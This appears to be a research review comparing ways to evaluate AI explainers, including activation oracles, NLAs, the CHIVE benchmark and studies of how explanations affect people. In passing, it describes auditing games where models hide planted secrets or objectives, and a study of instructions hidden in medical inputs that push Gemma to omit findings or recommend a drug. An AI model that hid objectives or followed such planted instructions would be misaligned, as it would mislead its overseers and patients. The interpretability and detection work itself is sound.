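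For free text, agreement among repeated answers was the most dependable measure of confidence. In one case, the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer about a model hiding the word "blue", while their agreement scores were 75% and 10%. Five words with known answers were enough to choose a good level of randomness for sampling. An auditor with more labelled examples can get similar results from one answer, rather than 20, by rescaling the answer's probability.

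Asking for confidence as a number gave no useful signal on any oracle. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stated confidence was higher on average when the answer was wrong. Label scoring worked better with the same question, so the oracle's probabilities contain some information about uncertainty that the written number doesn't reflect.

Torrielli and colleagues point out that the hardest case is also the most important one for audits. Someone looking for a hidden objective has neither a list of candidates nor labelled examples. Auditors can still use agreement between samples to choose which answers to check first, and Bauer and colleagues use it to discard answers that the oracle doesn't repeat. But agreement catches only errors that vary between samples. If an oracle's guess about Maria Silva's favourite food is always "pizza", that answer will pass the check even if it is wrong.

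## How can explainers of different kinds be compared?

The most promising way to compare different kinds of explainers is to give each one's output to an observer and measure how much it improves the observer's predictions of the target model's behaviour. This measures usefulness rather than faithfulness, which has no common score because rationales, attributions and activation descriptions are different kinds of claims.

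*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by Google's Gemma-3-27B that illustrates the difference. A user showed Gemma a function that multiplies a number called "max" by a random fraction, rounds down and adds a number called "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b".

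An attribution for this mistake might give "max" and "min" high scores, which is a claim about which words mattered. A rationale might state that the function picks a number between its minimum and its maximum, which is a claim about why the answer is right. In the blog version of *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which is a claim about what an activation represents. Each needs its own test, because an activation can't be rebuilt from a heat map, and deleting the highest-scoring words requires scores, which a written explanation doesn't have.

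| Test | Used on | What it measures | How an unfaithful explanation could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human reasons | Rationales | Whether the wording or meaning is close to what people wrote | It imitates people, whatever the target used |
| Planted hint | Rationales | Whether the explanation mentions a hint that changed the answer | It mentions the hint but misstates its influence |
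| Word insertion | Rationales | Whether the explanation mentions an added word that changed the answer | It repeats the whole input |
| Deletion | Attributions | How far the prediction falls without the top-ranked parts | The target reacts to the gaps, not to the missing evidence |
| Match with reference scores | Attributions | Agreement with a slower method | It reproduces that method's errors |
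| Reconstruction | NLA descriptions | Whether the text identifies the activation | False words serve as a private code |
| Fact-check against the input | Activation descriptions | Whether the claims fit the text | It recovers the text and nothing else |
| Auditing game | Activation descriptions | Whether an auditor finds a planted secret | It reflects a crude trace of the fine-tuning |
| Predicting behaviour | Any kind | Whether an observer predicts the target better | It contains facts that would help with any model |

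Researchers have used word insertion on rationales since 2023, according to *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025).

Even explainers that read the same activation can be hard to compare. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language model split the outputs of NLAs and activation oracles into short concepts and checked whether one explainer's output supported another's concepts. The overlap was between 9% and 25%, on a scale where 0% is the overlap after shuffling the outputs. Both descriptions could be true, since an activation holds many kinds of information, but neither can be used to judge whether the other is correct.

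### Should definitions come before new methods?

*Position*, a paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that researchers have been inventing explanation methods before deciding what the explanations are for. It recommends defining the purpose first, stating which properties an explanation needs for that purpose, testing for those properties, and working out what a user can do with the result.

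Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether a saliency map is faithful, because a map can pass one test and fail another. One test randomises the model's weights and checks whether the map changes. Another alters the highlighted pixels, and a third retrains the model without them. A faithful map can also be useless. For example, a map that highlights a breast lesion a radiologist has already found doesn't help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next.

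To find out how common these problems are, the researchers had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes/no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to Gemini, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

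They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods:

- 18 had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 because it had rigorous research behind it.
- 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.
- 8 had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.
- 26 said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately.

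Most respondents found explanations helpful, although many could not tell whether the explanations were any good. The survey is small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer.

Some researchers do not want one universal benchmark. They suggest replacing real users with an automated score only after a study with real users shows that the score predicts success on a particular task. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, is more hopeful about a shared challenge and compares it to ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that became the accepted measure of progress in computer vision. Purpose-specific testing is awkward for a general-purpose explainer. Its main attraction is that people can use it for many purposes, and each purpose would need a separate evaluation.

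### The case for going ahead

Moshkovitz and colleagues also discuss reasons to keep developing methods now. Existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on, and quick experiments may help practitioners sooner. In deep learning, successful methods came well before any theory of why they worked. They reply that deep learning had clear scores that kept improving, while explainability has no comparable signal of progress.

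Tasks with known answers can provide a signal for comparing explainers, at least for narrow purposes. For example, Karvonen and colleagues used activation oracles to look for planted secret words. They could score the oracles by counting the words found, without first agreeing on what an explanation is.

Dingeto's artificial stories allow even finer checks. The explainer receives an activation from a fixed point in the middle of each story. The character's name appears both before and after that point, so the target has to retain it. The place and object appear only before the point, and the activity and ending only after it. Because a program chose the ending at random, the activation cannot contain it, so any specific claim about the ending can be identified as a guess without a judge.

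Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested whether explanations help detect instructions hidden in medical text and images. The instructions were meant to make Gemma-3-27B leave out findings or recommend a particular drug. A language model that could not see the input looked for signs of manipulation, either in Gemma's answers or in explanations from a publicly released NLA. In all eight conditions, it detected more cases from the explanations (14% to 98%) than from the answers (0% to 53%), with few false alarms.

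The result is encouraging for a general explainer because the same NLA worked on discharge letters and medical images without training for this task, though there were only 19 images in each condition. The result carried over only partly to another target, Llama-3.3-70B. Explanations for that model revealed nearly all the omissions, but in one of the drug conditions the judge flagged manipulated inputs no more often than clean ones.

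However, the study did not compare the NLA with a judge that could read the input and might have found the hidden instruction there. Hauke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear classifier detected such instructions from activations with error rates of about 1%. An explainer can therefore be more useful than reading the answer alone but still worse than a simpler tool.

I think this settles most of the dispute, since a test with a known answer is itself a purpose-specific evaluation. Passing such a test does not show that an explainer will work on behaviour nobody planted.

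### Prediction as a common scale

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare different explanation methods on one scale. Their benchmark, ALMANACS, scores an explanation by how well it helps a language model predict the target model's behaviour on new inputs. It covers twelve safety-related topics, such as ethical reasoning.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions, rationales and descriptions of internal concepts as explanations of text classifiers, which identify, for example, the sentiment of a film review or a person's occupation. A language model called the simulator saw examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted how the classifier would label new texts.

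Explanations made little difference, because the simulator could usually predict the classifier's label without them. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 70% with only a task description and the names of the possible labels. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both models.

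The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference to a method's average score. On one set of occupations, two methods both averaged 0.712, although one described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor" and the other used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

Replacing the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well merely by revealing that Class_0 means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tested explanations that did nothing else, and these beat every real concept-based method. They recommend including such explanations as a baseline, testing with more of the target's mistakes and using several simulators.

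### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a more demanding test called CHIVE, which uses behaviour that nobody planted. The Gemma coding mistake is one of its cases. CHIVE works in four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
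4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The explanation from the third step may be wrong, so the researchers take the correct answers only from the measured effects of the edits. Each test question describes an edit and asks whether it would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. The researchers leave out cases in between. Renaming the numbers reduced the frequency of Gemma's coding mistake from 87% to 3%, so the answer for that edit is yes.

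A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the answer to a question about Gemma is yes. It uses either the conversation alone or the conversation and up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 questions, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
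|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools also didn't help with a second target, Qwen3-8B, or with different numbers of tool calls. Another model, Claude Fable 5, ran overnight to search for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none.

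#### Why the tools did not help

The predictor did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes/no answer on 16% of the questions where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't. Most of these changes were towards "no effect", so its accuracy fell on the questions where the edit mattered and rose on the others.

The main problem was that the output rarely connected cause and effect. An NLA might mention the function's parameter names and a wrong range, but both were already visible in the conversation. The NLA explanations that Opus requested stated the causal link for only three of 479 questions where the edit mattered. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the conversation-only prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

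Some clues were misleading. In one case, a user asked about streaming goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, so Opus decided that changing the default would have no effect, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

This also helps explain why the same tools do better in auditing games, where an auditor can look for anything out of place in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt.

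Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs help researchers think of new hypotheses. They described the behaviour in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every case and both models. One case was the Russian reply to an English message, which was caused by mismatched training data. The NLA may still have helped researchers choose between plausible causes, but they may not have needed it to think of the right one. However, the test may have been too easy, since the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes.

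#### Is CHIVE a good common yardstick?

CHIVE's answers come from experiments rather than a judge's opinion of an explanation, and anyone can give the predictor a different explainer's output. CHIVE also includes an input-only baseline, which studies often leave out. Each investigation costs about $2, so researchers can afford to build large tests.

CHIVE is less suitable for some attribution methods. It does not allow tools to edit the prompt or the activations, because the answer they must predict is the result of an edit. Kernel SHAP reruns the target model on altered inputs, so it could come close to running the experiment. A pretrained explainer that estimates attribution scores without rerunning the target would be allowed, but the researchers did not test one.

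A low score also does not show that an activation description is false. The phrase about a random integer between min and max could accurately describe Gemma's activation even if it did not help anyone predict the effect of renaming the numbers. Anthropic often uses these tools for claims about what a model believed, such as whether it knew that it was hiding something. CHIVE does not test these claims directly. But the researchers point out that people usually care about such a belief because they think the model would have acted differently without it, which is a causal claim.

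The 1,294 questions about Gemma are also a selected subset of 4,433 possible ones. Filtering and balancing removed the others, mostly because they had unclear causes, edits that changed several things at once or results that did not repeat. The highest score a tool could achieve on the remaining questions without running the experiment is unknown.

In a similar test, Mayne and colleagues got a more positive result with written self-explanations, which helped observers predict the answers of all 18 models tested. One likely reason is that observers can often read in a self-explanation which feature mattered, such as a patient's age, but must infer it from the output of activation tools. The observers also differed, and Opus 4.8 may have had less to gain than the weaker observer models in Mayne and colleagues' study.

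There is some evidence that an explainer's score depends partly on the observer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour and tested these on CHIVE's questions. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Comparisons between explainers therefore need to use the same observers and the same questions.

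Training on the questions worked better. After training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B could predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, with AUROCs on new questions within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. But Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own after training on the same data, so the improvement does not seem to come from privileged access.

### Does one model's explanation work for another?

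In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Pal, Bau and Singh tested whether a chain of thought from one model leads others to the same answer. They used five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Another model removed any direct statement of the answer from the chain of thought, and the researchers then replaced each model's own reasoning with what remained.

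On MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate clinical values from patient notes, agreement between models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. On a test where models infer the instruction behind a set of examples, it rose from 54% to 62%. The best results came from chains of thought that several models wrote together, one sentence at a time.

The models also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, answered 45% of the medical questions correctly with no written reasoning, but only 24% with the smallest model's chain of thought. For one small model, reinforcement learning raised agreement among the readers of its reasoning from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

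Giving one model's explanation to another model tests whether the reasoning is easy to follow, which has little to do with whether it is faithful. If a chain of thought sets out every step of a calculation except the last, the second model can finish it, even if the first model reached its answer in a different way. But a faithful report of an odd habit might have no effect on a model that doesn't share the habit. The test also works only for explanations that help solve the task, so it cannot rank attributions or most activation descriptions.

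Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated the clarity of some of these chains of thought, and they tended to prefer those that produced more agreement among models. The comparison covered only four ways of generating the chains. Ratings are also a poor substitute for testing, since people may like reasoning that leads several models to the same mistake.

### What explanations do to people

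Explanations can lead people to overestimate a system. *The Illusion of Competence* reports a study in which 160 people judged answers to questions about pictures. The answers came from NLX-GPT, Uni-NLX and PJ-X, which had learned to write reasons from labelled examples. For half of the items, the researchers secretly gave the system a greyscale version of the picture that participants saw in colour. The researchers chose items that the system answered correctly in colour but incorrectly in greyscale.

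Half of the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. The researchers expected the explanations to expose the problem with colour. Instead, for the greyscale pictures, the average rating of the systems' ability to recognise colours rose from about 1.7 to 2.2 out of 5. Ratings of every other ability also rose.

The explanations did not reveal the fault because the systems inferred colours from context. Given a greyscale picture, NLX-GPT wrote that the trees were green. When a question mentioned yellow objects, it described a yellow cylinder. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations, did not reveal the fault either, since its scores for colour and greyscale differed by at most 0.02.

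The effect was moderate, and participants still rated the systems poorly when the answers were wrong. Each person also saw a mixture of systems and conditions, which made it hard to learn the weaknesses of any one system. People who used a single faulty system for longer might form a more accurate opinion of it.

A newer trial, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had a more favourable result. People saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, presented as a "robot's", and guessed its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second might ask about a sports car. The trial used 50 original questions with seven variations each. People predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately and felt more confident after reading its explanation. Each person guessed first without the explanation and then with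 it, so some of the improvement could come from getting a second try.

The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can help someone predict a system's next answer while also making the system seem more capable than it is. The studies also measured different things, since one collected opinions of the system and the other counted correct predictions. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a task, as Kayser and colleagues did when they tested clinicians' decisions about X-rays. None of these trials gave people activation descriptions. In CHIVE and most other tests of activation explainers, another language model read the descriptions.

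### When a model combines several kinds of data

Explaining each kind of data separately can be misleading. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One method highlights hazy areas in the X-ray, and another highlights "cough" in the notes. A doctor would assume that the model used both, although it may have relied on the notes alone.

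Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of such models. The first compares the explanation with the effect of removing one kind of data, or modality. If f(x) is the model's output and f(x₋ₘ) is its output after a blank replaces modality m, the change in output is

Δf_m = |f(x) − f(x₋ₘ)|.

If ΔE_m is the resulting change in the explanation for that modality, the requirement is

ΔE_m ≥ αΔf_m − β,

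where α is a positive constant and β is a tolerance for small differences. Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 90%, which falls to 30% without the notes and 88% without the X-ray. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the explanation for the notes must change by at least 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.25.

For the X-ray, the minimum is 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.04, so any explanation passes, including a map that highlights the lungs. Agarwal says the requirement should prevent an explainer from overstating a modality's role, but the formula only prevents understatement. Preventing overstatement would also require an upper limit on ΔE_m. Someone has to fix α and β in advance, because a large enough β would let almost anything pass.

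Removing one modality at a time can also miss interactions between modalities. If a patient's notes and X-ray each contain enough evidence for the diagnosis, removing either one doesn't change the model's answer, so both appear unimportant. Researchers would also have to remove both at once to find out whether the model uses them.

The second requirement, synergistic faithfulness, is that keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality should barely change the model's output, while removing only those parts should change it substantially. These are insertion and deletion tests for each modality, with the other modalities left in place, so they have the same problem with redundant evidence.

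The third requirement, unified stability, is that a tiny change to one modality should cause only a small change in the explanation for any modality. In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photograph of a dog does not change the model's caption, but it moves the concept "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador" in the explanation. An explainer could meet this requirement by giving the same explanation for everything, so stability is useful only alongside the other two. It can also conflict with faithfulness if the model itself is highly sensitive to tiny changes.

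Agarwal suggests building artificial tasks in which researchers know how much each modality contributes, but does not score existing explainers against these requirements. For instance, the correct answer could depend on the picture in some cases, on the text in others, and on both together in the rest. An explainer that always highlights both would fail in the first two groups, even if its highlights look convincing.
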